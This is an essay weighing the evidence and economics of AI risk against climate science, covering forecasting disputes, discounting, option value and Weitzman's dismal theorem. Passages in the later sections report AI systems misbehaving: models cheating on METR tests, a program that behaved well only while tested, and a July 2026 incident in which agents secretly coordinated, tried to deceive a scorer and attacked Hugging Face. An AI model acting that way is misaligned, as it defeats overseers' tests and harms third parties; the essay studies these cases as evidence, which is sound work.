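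He also says that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty, which would suggest that the treaty was unnecessary. His source is a 2013 post on a blog sceptical of climate science, and the claim is wrong. The target was for emissions to average 7% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In 2012, after a deep recession and a switch from coal to cheap gas, American emissions were still about 5% above the 1990 level.

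Economists have disputed the price of climate policy for decades. The Stern Report, which the British government published in October 2006, concluded that failing to act early would have ruinous consequences. Village Magazine's *Economissing the point* (2026) says the report also attacked how conventional economists used the discount rate, the annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. The choice of rate matters greatly over a century. Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. It would be worth paying about $250 billion for that policy today at a rate of 1.4% a year, roughly what Stern used, but less than $8 billion at 5%.

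Discounting is a weaker argument against AI rules than against climate policy, because the feared harm is much closer. At discount rates of 1.4% and 5%, $1 trillion of damage in ten years is worth about $870 billion and $614 billion today. A critic who used a high discount rate to argue against expensive climate policy would need a different argument against AI policy, probably that the danger is very unlikely.

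*Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, a paper for an economics conference, estimates how much a government should be willing to spend on reducing that risk. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

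The result depends heavily on the 1%, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a sound method for producing such figures. The result also concerns money spent on reducing the risk, such as research into controlling AI. A slowdown would also delay medicines and other benefits, and Broughel worries about that delay.

### Alarms that failed and alarms that came true

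CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". It cites a 1964 claim in the New Republic that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings from the early 1970s that the planet, which now has more than eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes nuclear war, pollution and global warming among the predicted causes of civilisation's end, though it accepts that each prediction should be considered on its own reasoning.

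A record like this is evidence, and someone who has heard twenty alarms come to nothing should be more doubtful about the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from past results, would put the chance that the twenty-first alarm is real at 1 in 22. That estimate leans high because the formula starts by treating every probability as equally likely. It still shows that a long run of failures can lower the odds a great deal without making them negligible. As with past upheavals, the record can include only dangers that humanity survived.

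The famine forecasts were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines that decade killed a few million people, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere. New varieties helped raise India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The forecasters can't claim that their warning averted the disaster, because Ehrlich had said that nothing could. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. In 1976–77 India's government, which regarded population growth as an emergency, sterilised more than eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force.

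Another forecast looked accurate for decades before it failed. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday Friday*, Pielke (2026) checked the forecast on that date. The curve implied about five billion people in 1990, close to the true figure, but 26.6 billion in 2020. Families had begun to choose to have fewer children as incomes rose and schooling spread. The researchers had extended a trend without asking what would keep it going, and anyone who extends the trend in AI's progress that way could make the same mistake.

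So far, though, the people who expected AI's progress to stop have been the ones who were wrong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander complains that Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, has found further progress implausible with each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019. Noahpinion recounts in *AI biosecurity* that the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks.

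Some items on the critics' lists were never really scientific alarms. Broughel, for example, cites Time and Newsweek for claims of global cooling in the 1970s, but a 2008 review of research papers from 1965 to 1979 found seven that pointed to cooling and 44 that pointed to warming.

Warnings of scarcity have an especially poor record because when a material runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. The economist William Nordhaus, Ted's uncle, made this argument against forecasts of industrial collapse in the 1970s. He also published the first serious study of the costs of climate change. The two positions are consistent because the harm from carbon dioxide is an externality, so no price rises to curb emissions as the gas builds up in the atmosphere. Part of the danger from AI is also an externality, so warnings about AI resemble warnings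 about pollution more than warnings about scarcity.

Warnings about pollution have proved more accurate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. They had identified a mechanism but had not yet seen any damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 NASA scientists used a model to estimate that, without the agreement, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

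It is hard to credit Molina and Rowland fully for their warning, because nobody will ever observe a 2065 in which governments had not acted. If people heed a warning and nothing terrible follows, the outcome looks the same as it would after a false alarm. This case is easier to judge because part of the predicted harm, the ozone hole, happened before governments acted and showed that the chemistry was right.

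A comparison of countries suggests that the alarm over the year 2000 computer bug was at least partly overdone. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that they would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Repairs cost an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, and very little went wrong. Some of the repairs were necessary, because programmers had found real faults. But Italy and Russia, which had done far less to prepare, also had few serious problems.

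A global AI catastrophe would leave no unaffected country for comparison. If governments regulate AI and nothing terrible happens, critics could call the warnings another false alarm, and nobody could prove them wrong. Warnings with dates are easier to judge. Amodei's period of six to 12 months ends in September 2027. By then, outside testers should be able to say whether a swarm of agents could do what he feared, even if none has done it.

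## How the evidence for AI risk compares with climate science

The evidence for AI risk is not as good as the evidence for climate change, though comparing the two may lead people to assume it is. Even people who want urgent action on AI admit the difference. Chatonsky, who would like an IPCC for AI, calls the mechanism of AI misalignment "contested". But in both fields some claims are much better tested than others, so how large the gap looks depends on which claims one compares.

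### What climate scientists can show

Scientists understood the mechanism of global warming long before they could detect any warming. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5°C or 6°C. The IPCC now considers 2.5°C to 4°C likely, so his estimate was too high, but he was right about the effect and roughly right about its size.

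The measurements also go back a long way. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 425. Thermometer records cover much of the world from about 1850, and several research groups compile them separately.

Climate scientists also test rival explanations for the warming, a process they call attribution, because a mechanism and a trend don't prove causation. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower part and cool the stratosphere above it, which is the pattern instruments have recorded. Researchers also run their models with and without human influence, and only the runs that include it reproduce the warming. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that people had caused practically all of the roughly 1.1°C of warming since the late nineteenth century.

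The evidence for AI risk is much less complete than the evidence for climate change. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that people assessing the danger of misaligned AI must rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the single precedent of human evolution producing intelligence, and the behaviour of present systems, which may differ greatly from future ones. The evidence on microplastics, whose effects on health remain unclear, falls between the two.

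### Old projections and later temperatures

Climate scientists can also point to forecasts that came true. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, is the most systematic check. It found that ten of 17 old projections were consistent with later temperatures, rising to 14 after a correction for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The correction matters because a model that is right about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases can still predict the wrong temperature if it is given the wrong emissions, and that error is not a failure of climate science.

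To separate the two, the team used forcing, the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. They divided the warming in each projection by the increase in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre in a decade and the temperature rises by 0.2°C, the result is 1.85°C per doubling. They did the same calculation with real measurements and compared the results.

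James Hansen's 1988 projections show why it is fair to judge a climate model separately from the emissions it assumes. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, and critics have often cited it. Much of the error came from the forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming), which grew 27% faster in his scenario than in reality, mainly because he expected more methane and more CFCs and related gases. The warming his model predicted for a given forcing was consistent with the measurements.

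Before the correction, four projections showed too much warming and three too little. If climate scientists had habitually exaggerated, the errors should have leaned more towards overestimates. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, and scores ranged from 0.19 for a 1971 paper to 0.93 for one of Hansen's projections from 1981.

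A few of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out both the delay in warming caused by the oceans and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Still, the IPCC included the comparison, with an updated temperature record, in a figure in its 2021 assessment, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that the world is warming at about the rate past models projected, but acknowledged real uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is.

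This evidence concerns the planet's average temperature, which is the best-tested part of climate science. It doesn't test forecasts of how many people a hotter world would kill, or whether societies would collapse. Comparing a temperature projection with an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI therefore sets the strongest part of climate science against the weakest part of AI risk research.

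Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are a closer equivalent of temperature projections, and they have been wrong in both directions. In 1973 a report for the British government described researchers' disappointment with 25 years of work. Japan's government later spent about $850 million on an AI project that ended in 1992 far short of its aims. More recent forecasters have usually underestimated progress. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The median prediction was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

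### Probabilities without a method

Forecasting what AI will do to humanity is harder still. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such forecasts. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI.

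One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for AI, including animals that went extinct, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether a company will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

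A forecaster can also reason from theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical object, whereas AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, which nobody has equations to predict.

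That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The 2022 tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer among AI experts was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, but few changed their minds.

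Forecasters' track records reveal almost nothing about how well they predict rare events, so we can't settle disagreements about AI risk by trusting whoever has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. The first always reports it. The second does too, but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing from their scores that the first is better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The second forecaster could therefore give a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance, ten thousand times too high, and still have an excellent record. Climate models are much easier to test, because every year brings another temperature to compare with the projection.

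Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear AI are more likely to forecast its risks. These suspicions are reasonable. But Normal Tech also says that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, and the superforecasters were off by ten years on the mathematics question.

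If AI has no reference class, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, neither critics nor advocates can use past cases to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. This applies to CSIS's list of panics that came to nothing as well as to the advocates' list of PFAS and asbestos. Either list may still offer useful lessons about how people respond to warnings.

### Forecasts since 2022

Estimates have not converged in later studies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, and some very large answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of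 an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The most recent figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. The institute had also run the 2022 tournament. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and it asked separately about a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly. The median expert gave these answers:

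| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it gives society less time to adapt.

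Other experts have given much higher figures for something they also call a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. The panel estimated that if governments and organisations add no new protections, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

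That study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, enough to meet the financial threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills over 800 million people, which its experts understandably thought far less likely.

Different definitions may not explain everything, though. The institute also asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, but no more than about a one-in-four chance by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with Saeri's panel, which gave each of 18 separate risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by about the same date, with the same threshold for financial losses and a far higher one for deaths.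 Saeri's panel could also count losses that build up over several years and political damage that has no price, which may account for part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Climate scientists also disagree, but less widely. The top of the IPCC's likely range for warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide is less than twice the bottom. The worried group's estimate of existential risk from AI was more than 150 times the sceptics'.

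### What would happen if nobody acted

To judge what a policy would achieve, a government needs a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the policy. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that the baseline is reasonably clear for climate change but not for AI. Without a tax or a law, a power company gains nothing by capturing its carbon dioxide, so economists can model a world in which nobody tries. But an AI company has to make its system do what customers want, which is also part of making it safe. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that, without regulation, AI would become far more capable while nobody worked on controlling it.

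The same reader uses asteroids to show how this makes the forecasts hard to interpret. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of being hit is lower than the chance that one is on course. It would be foolish to use the lower figure to argue against deflection, because that figure assumes governments will try it. Likewise, someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard to prevent it.

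Small changes in a question can shift what people assume. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers adapted the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment but added a note about AI being "unimpeded". Attendees' average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word as one possible reason for the difference, along with the kind of people who attend such events and the rapid progress of AI between the survey and the event.

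The climate baseline, a world without climate policy, is harder to define than the comment implies. Some emissions cuts would happen anyway, because airlines save fuel to save money and solar power is now cheap enough that some companies choose it without a subsidy. For years researchers also used a scenario with implausible amounts of coal to represent the baseline. Climate modellers can enter a new emissions figure and run the model again, but nobody has a model of AI risk to rerun.

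The missing baseline matters less if ordinary business takes care of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will keep people in control mostly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit and outlasted both. They concede that business incentives did not make social media safe, because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than a car crash is.

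Dangerous AI could resemble either case. A customer notices when a chatbot gives rude or useless answers, and the developer trains it to stop. The blog Cold Takes argues that this doesn't show the market will take care of safety, because such training makes AI look safer but may not remove faults that the developer can't see. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found models that cheated on its tests although they knew that their users would not want it (METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*). Ordinary commercial pressure had not prevented the cheating.

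Forecasters can address part of the problem by estimating risks both with and without a policy. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to consider business as usual and a scenario with practical safety measures. The panel gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five with the measures in place. These estimates are still opinion, but they are more informative for a minister than a single probability of doom because they include a judgement about how much a policy would help.

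### What an unreliable number leaves open

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers make predictions anyway, in vaguer terms. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers may take that word to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they would give for phrases such as "probable" and "little chance", their answers varied widely.

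Numerical forecasts also let people see opinion change as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February they gave it a 70% chance, while some newspapers were still arguing that there would be no war. Russia invaded on 24 February. For AI, forecasters could list in advance the events that should worry a government, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, and say how worrying each would be.

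The successful forecast of the invasion of Ukraine supports forecasting in general but gives little support to forecasts of extinction, because the invasion showed within weeks that the forecast was right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check. The defence of forecasting is strongest for early signs of danger, where the two sides disagree little.

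A more serious objection is that an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Another of their readers asks how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They don't fully answer this, but they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures, so they examine only the reasons why estimates may be too high. Chatonsky puts the burden on "the people saying everything is fine". More accurate forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because it is about which side has to persuade the other.

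Garfinkel offers a good explanation of why AI ranks so high among existential risks when the evidence is so thin. Suppose people hear about several dangers and at first give each a 10% chance of destroying humanity. If they could study each one properly, they would probably become less worried about nine in ten. But they can study only some of them. Their estimates for those mostly fall, while their estimates for the dangers nobody can analyse stay near 10%, which puts those dangers at the top of the list. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change, but called the case for AI risk the most speculative in the book.

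So AI's place at the top may partly reflect ignorance. Garfinkel does not conclude that people should stop worrying, because understanding the risk better could make them much more worried. Scientists have studied warming so thoroughly that people can be fairly confident it won't cause extinction, but nobody can yet be that confident about AI.

More observation can sometimes settle whether a risk is real. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and within weeks further measurements had nearly ruled it out. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true probability may be zero and research could show that it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. AI researchers can't observe future systems, so they study current ones and try to judge whether their faults are early versions of something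 worse.

### Whether today's faults lead to loss of control

Future warming will come from the same process as today's, so nobody needs to make that judgement about carbon dioxide. An exchange in 2021 concerned whether the same is true of AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that fear of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI already does. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that this was like telling people not to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing wildfires.

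In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader, Eugene Norman, objects to comparing AI risk with climate change. He writes that climate change now and climate change later "are the same thing but accelerated", whereas nothing guarantees that a program built for one task will lead to superintelligence. He thinks it never will, because algorithms do not become self-aware.

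Alexander replies that AI can be dangerous without self-awareness, just as a submarine can be dangerous without being able to swim. Programs that lack self-awareness already beat people at chess. He also sees no sharp line between narrow and general AI. The program AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it could not do something as different as designing a rocket. By 2021 a newer system could play simple games that were not in its training. He expected researchers to keep widening the range of tasks that a single system could do.

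Other readers thought this was the wrong kind of progress. One imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving and sets up a committee to prevent explosions that destroy whole cities. He would be right about the trend, but his committee could do nothing useful about nuclear weapons, which depend on physics that nobody would discover for another five centuries. Another pointed out that piling up stones will never produce a modern skyscraper. Alexander answered that such comparisons only repeat what each person already believes about AI.

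So far, progress in AI abilities supports Alexander's view. Over the past five years, companies have gone from the systems of 2021 to ones that settle famous mathematical problems, largely by training the same broad kind of network with more data and computing power and by rewarding it for correct solutions.

But a system can become more capable without becoming harder to control. For the climate comparison to hold, the faults would have to come from one process that continues as AI improves. The best candidate is the practice of rewarding a result that developers can measure, which is never quite the result they want. In 2016 a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Alexander's post mentions another program that detected when its makers were testing it, behaved well until the test was over and then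 resumed its earlier behaviour. The models that METR caught cheating in 2025 had raised their scores in the same way, but they could also recognise that people would object.

This looks like one process producing more serious results as the systems improve, but it is much less regular than warming. Nobody can say how much extra cheating comes with each improvement in ability, and developers can train some of it away. A system that cheats to pass a test doesn't necessarily have goals that continue after the test, which a lasting takeover would probably require.

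Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to correct such faults early. They wrote in 2025 that if a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They also thought that agents trained to pursue one goal single-mindedly would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

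### The July attack as evidence

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to both predictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026), their most common reason was to learn how the test calculated their scores so that they could fool or tamper with the scoring. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their cheating. They tried hard to deceive the scorer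 but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI shut down the main model afterwards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. But by then the agents had been attacking another company for days, and they had been effective. An organisation may well refuse to give important work to a system that breaks rules, but this system did damage even though nobody had trusted it with important work.

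People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts. One contributor to LessWrong's discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* wrote that AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour long ago and that it had now happened. Another blamed the test, in which the investigators estimate that 30–40% of the programs the agents had to break into could not be beaten in the intended way. Impossible tasks are a well-known way to make AI cheat. The Breakthrough Journal similarly says that the agents had learned in training to use methods that human hackers have used for decades, and that alarmed commentators drew conclusions far beyond the conditions of the test.

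The two readings are more compatible than they sound, because the journal's account of training that rewarded cheating matches what safety researchers had warned about. The attack is good evidence for this part of the researchers' argument, and for the claim that many agents can work together on such a scheme without being told to. It is weak evidence that AI will try to take control from people, because these agents were only trying to get a pass mark. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people into giving access.

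To separate the effects of the training and the test, researchers would need the equivalent of a climate model's two runs. They could give the same model a test in which every task was possible, or turn its usual safeguards back on, and see whether it still cheated. METR's team could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose. The scope also covered mainly one week, 7–13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

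Unlike climate scientists, the investigators also had to rely on the kind of system they were studying to interpret their evidence. They used AI to read the records, including an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. It sometimes made malicious acts sound less serious than they were.

METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). METR wants the companies to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Those could be more informative than the Hugging Face incident alone, because a fault that recurs across developers and tasks is unlikely to come from one badly designed test.

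## Whether to act now or wait for more evidence

Researchers will learn more about why AI agents cheat and whether better training prevents it, so a government might reasonably wait until they do. Environmental economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. Here, waiting means the government doesn't act while companies continue developing AI. A pause in AI development therefore counts as acting now, even though the companies would be stopping their work.

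### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how a government should decide whether to develop a wild area when it doesn't yet know what the area is worth. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or 18. Biologists will know which in ten years. The valley is worth 9 on average, so building now looks slightly better than never building.

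But the government can wait for the biologists. If the valley proves worthless, the government builds the dam late and gets, say, 8. If the valley proves valuable, the government keeps it and gets 18. The average is 13, which beats both other plans. Waiting is better because the government can still build the dam later but can't restore a flooded valley. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

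Option value favours early restraint on pollution, since carbon dioxide stays in the air if it turns out to be more harmful than people thought. But spending can be irreversible too. If a power company scraps a coal plant thirty years early and warming turns out to be mild, it can't get its money back. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that the first kind of irreversibility favours acting early and the second favours waiting, so a government can't decide whether to cut emissions now from option value alone.

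With AI, both acting and waiting could have effects that can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, which favours restraint. But if an American pause let China take the lead, Congress could not recover it by repealing the pause. How hard a rule is to reverse also depends on how legislators write it. If the danger proves imaginary, a law that requires testing and expires after three years is much easier to drop than a long ban that scatters research teams.

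### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of causing harm of 100. A government that acts now loses 3, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 80% of the harm. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is 3 + 20*p*.

A government that waits learns whether the danger is real before it has to decide. If there is no danger, it loses nothing. If there is, it acts at a loss of 3 and averts a share *e* of the harm. Its expected loss is therefore *p* × (100 × (1 − *e*) + 3).

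At a probability of 10%, acting now loses 5. Waiting loses 8.3 if late action averts only 20% of the harm, but 2.3 if it averts 80%. The two policies break even when late action averts about 53%. The same formulas give the probability above which acting now is better:

| Share of the harm that late action averts | Acting now is better above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | Never |

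If late action works as well as early action, there is no reason to act before knowing whether the danger is real, however large the harm. Raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold in the top row to about 0.5%, but the bottom row stays at "never". To justify early government action, an advocate who describes an enormous catastrophe therefore also has to show that acting late would fail.

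Much of the dispute over AI comes from disagreement about how much harm governments could still prevent if they waited. People who expect harm to build up gradually, as warming does, can assume that governments will notice it in time to prevent most of it. People who fear a sudden loss of control think late action would prevent very little. The two groups could agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about whether to act now.

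Several of the example's assumptions favor waiting. It assumes that the government learns the full truth at no cost before the harm occurs, and then acts at once. Governments had a good account of climate change in 1990 but spent decades negotiating. The share of harm that late action averts therefore depends on politics as well as technology. The example also assumes that acting late costs no more than acting early, whereas delay has raised the cost of meeting climate targets.

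In another respect, the example overstates the case for acting now, because it assumes that early action averts 80% of the harm. That might be about right for a problem with a known remedy, but Hinton himself has said that it isn't clear what to do about loss of control. If the probability stays at 10% and late action averts 20% of the harm, early action has to avert at least 47% to beat waiting. If early action averts only 30%, the government does no better than if it had never acted.

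The example also offers only two choices, although a government can start small and do more as it learns. It gives no extra weight to the worst outcome, and climate economists have long argued about whether to do so.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this method can fail when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss shrinks slowly as the loss gets larger.

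When possible losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, an analysis of expected loss depends almost entirely on the worst cases, about which people know least. As an invented example, suppose a loss of 10 has a 10% chance. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, these losses add 1, then 2, then 4, then 8 to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss is instead 100 times less likely, they add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and the total stays near 1.1.

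Weitzman thought the distribution of possible climate outcomes might have a fat tail because scientists have to estimate the climate's sensitivity from limited data, and they are unsure how far off their estimate could be. This uncertainty about the error makes extreme outcomes more probable than the estimate alone would suggest. More data helps only slowly, since extreme outcomes are rare and the record contains few or none.

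Weitzman also assumed that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does in a formula economists commonly use. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that a society should give up almost anything for a little more safety. Weitzman named this result the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he concluded that the small chance of disaster could matter more than the discount rate, which economists had been arguing about since the Stern Report.

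Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how economists choose probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The distribution's tail has to be fat enough and people have to be sufficiently averse to risk, and many uncertain situations don't meet these conditions. If consumption can't fall below some floor, or if there is a limit to how bad ruin can be, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. Without such a limit, a society would have to spend nearly all its income to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, which no society does.

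Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, which is probably the best way to read him. The theorem shows that an analysis that leaves out extreme outcomes may be badly wrong, but it doesn't prove that climate policy deserves unlimited money.

The theorem itself applies poorly to human extinction from AI. Once an economist puts a finite value on people's lives, extinction is a very large but fixed loss, and the expected loss is that value times the probability of extinction, with no endless series of worse outcomes to add up. Counting all future generations makes the loss far larger, but the same larger value then applies to pandemics and any other danger that AI might reduce.

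Weitzman's point about uncertainty does apply to AI. Suppose an official is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure the official thinks most likely. Years without a disaster would not lower that average much, because future systems will differ from present ones. But the average depends heavily on the 10% figure, which people will not accept if they think nobody has a sound method for estimating such probabilities.

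The legal scholar Noam Kolt similarly proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules give more weight to the worst outcomes, partly because conventional analysis encourages officials to dismiss risks that look improbable or are hard to measure. That criticism is fair, but a regulator who accepts it still has to decide how much more weight to give those outcomes.

### How much to spend

Economists have also modeled AI risk itself. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who estimated that removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, compares the problem to Covid-19 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The pandemic threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by staying at home. Jones concedes that nobody thinks 4% was exactly the right amount.

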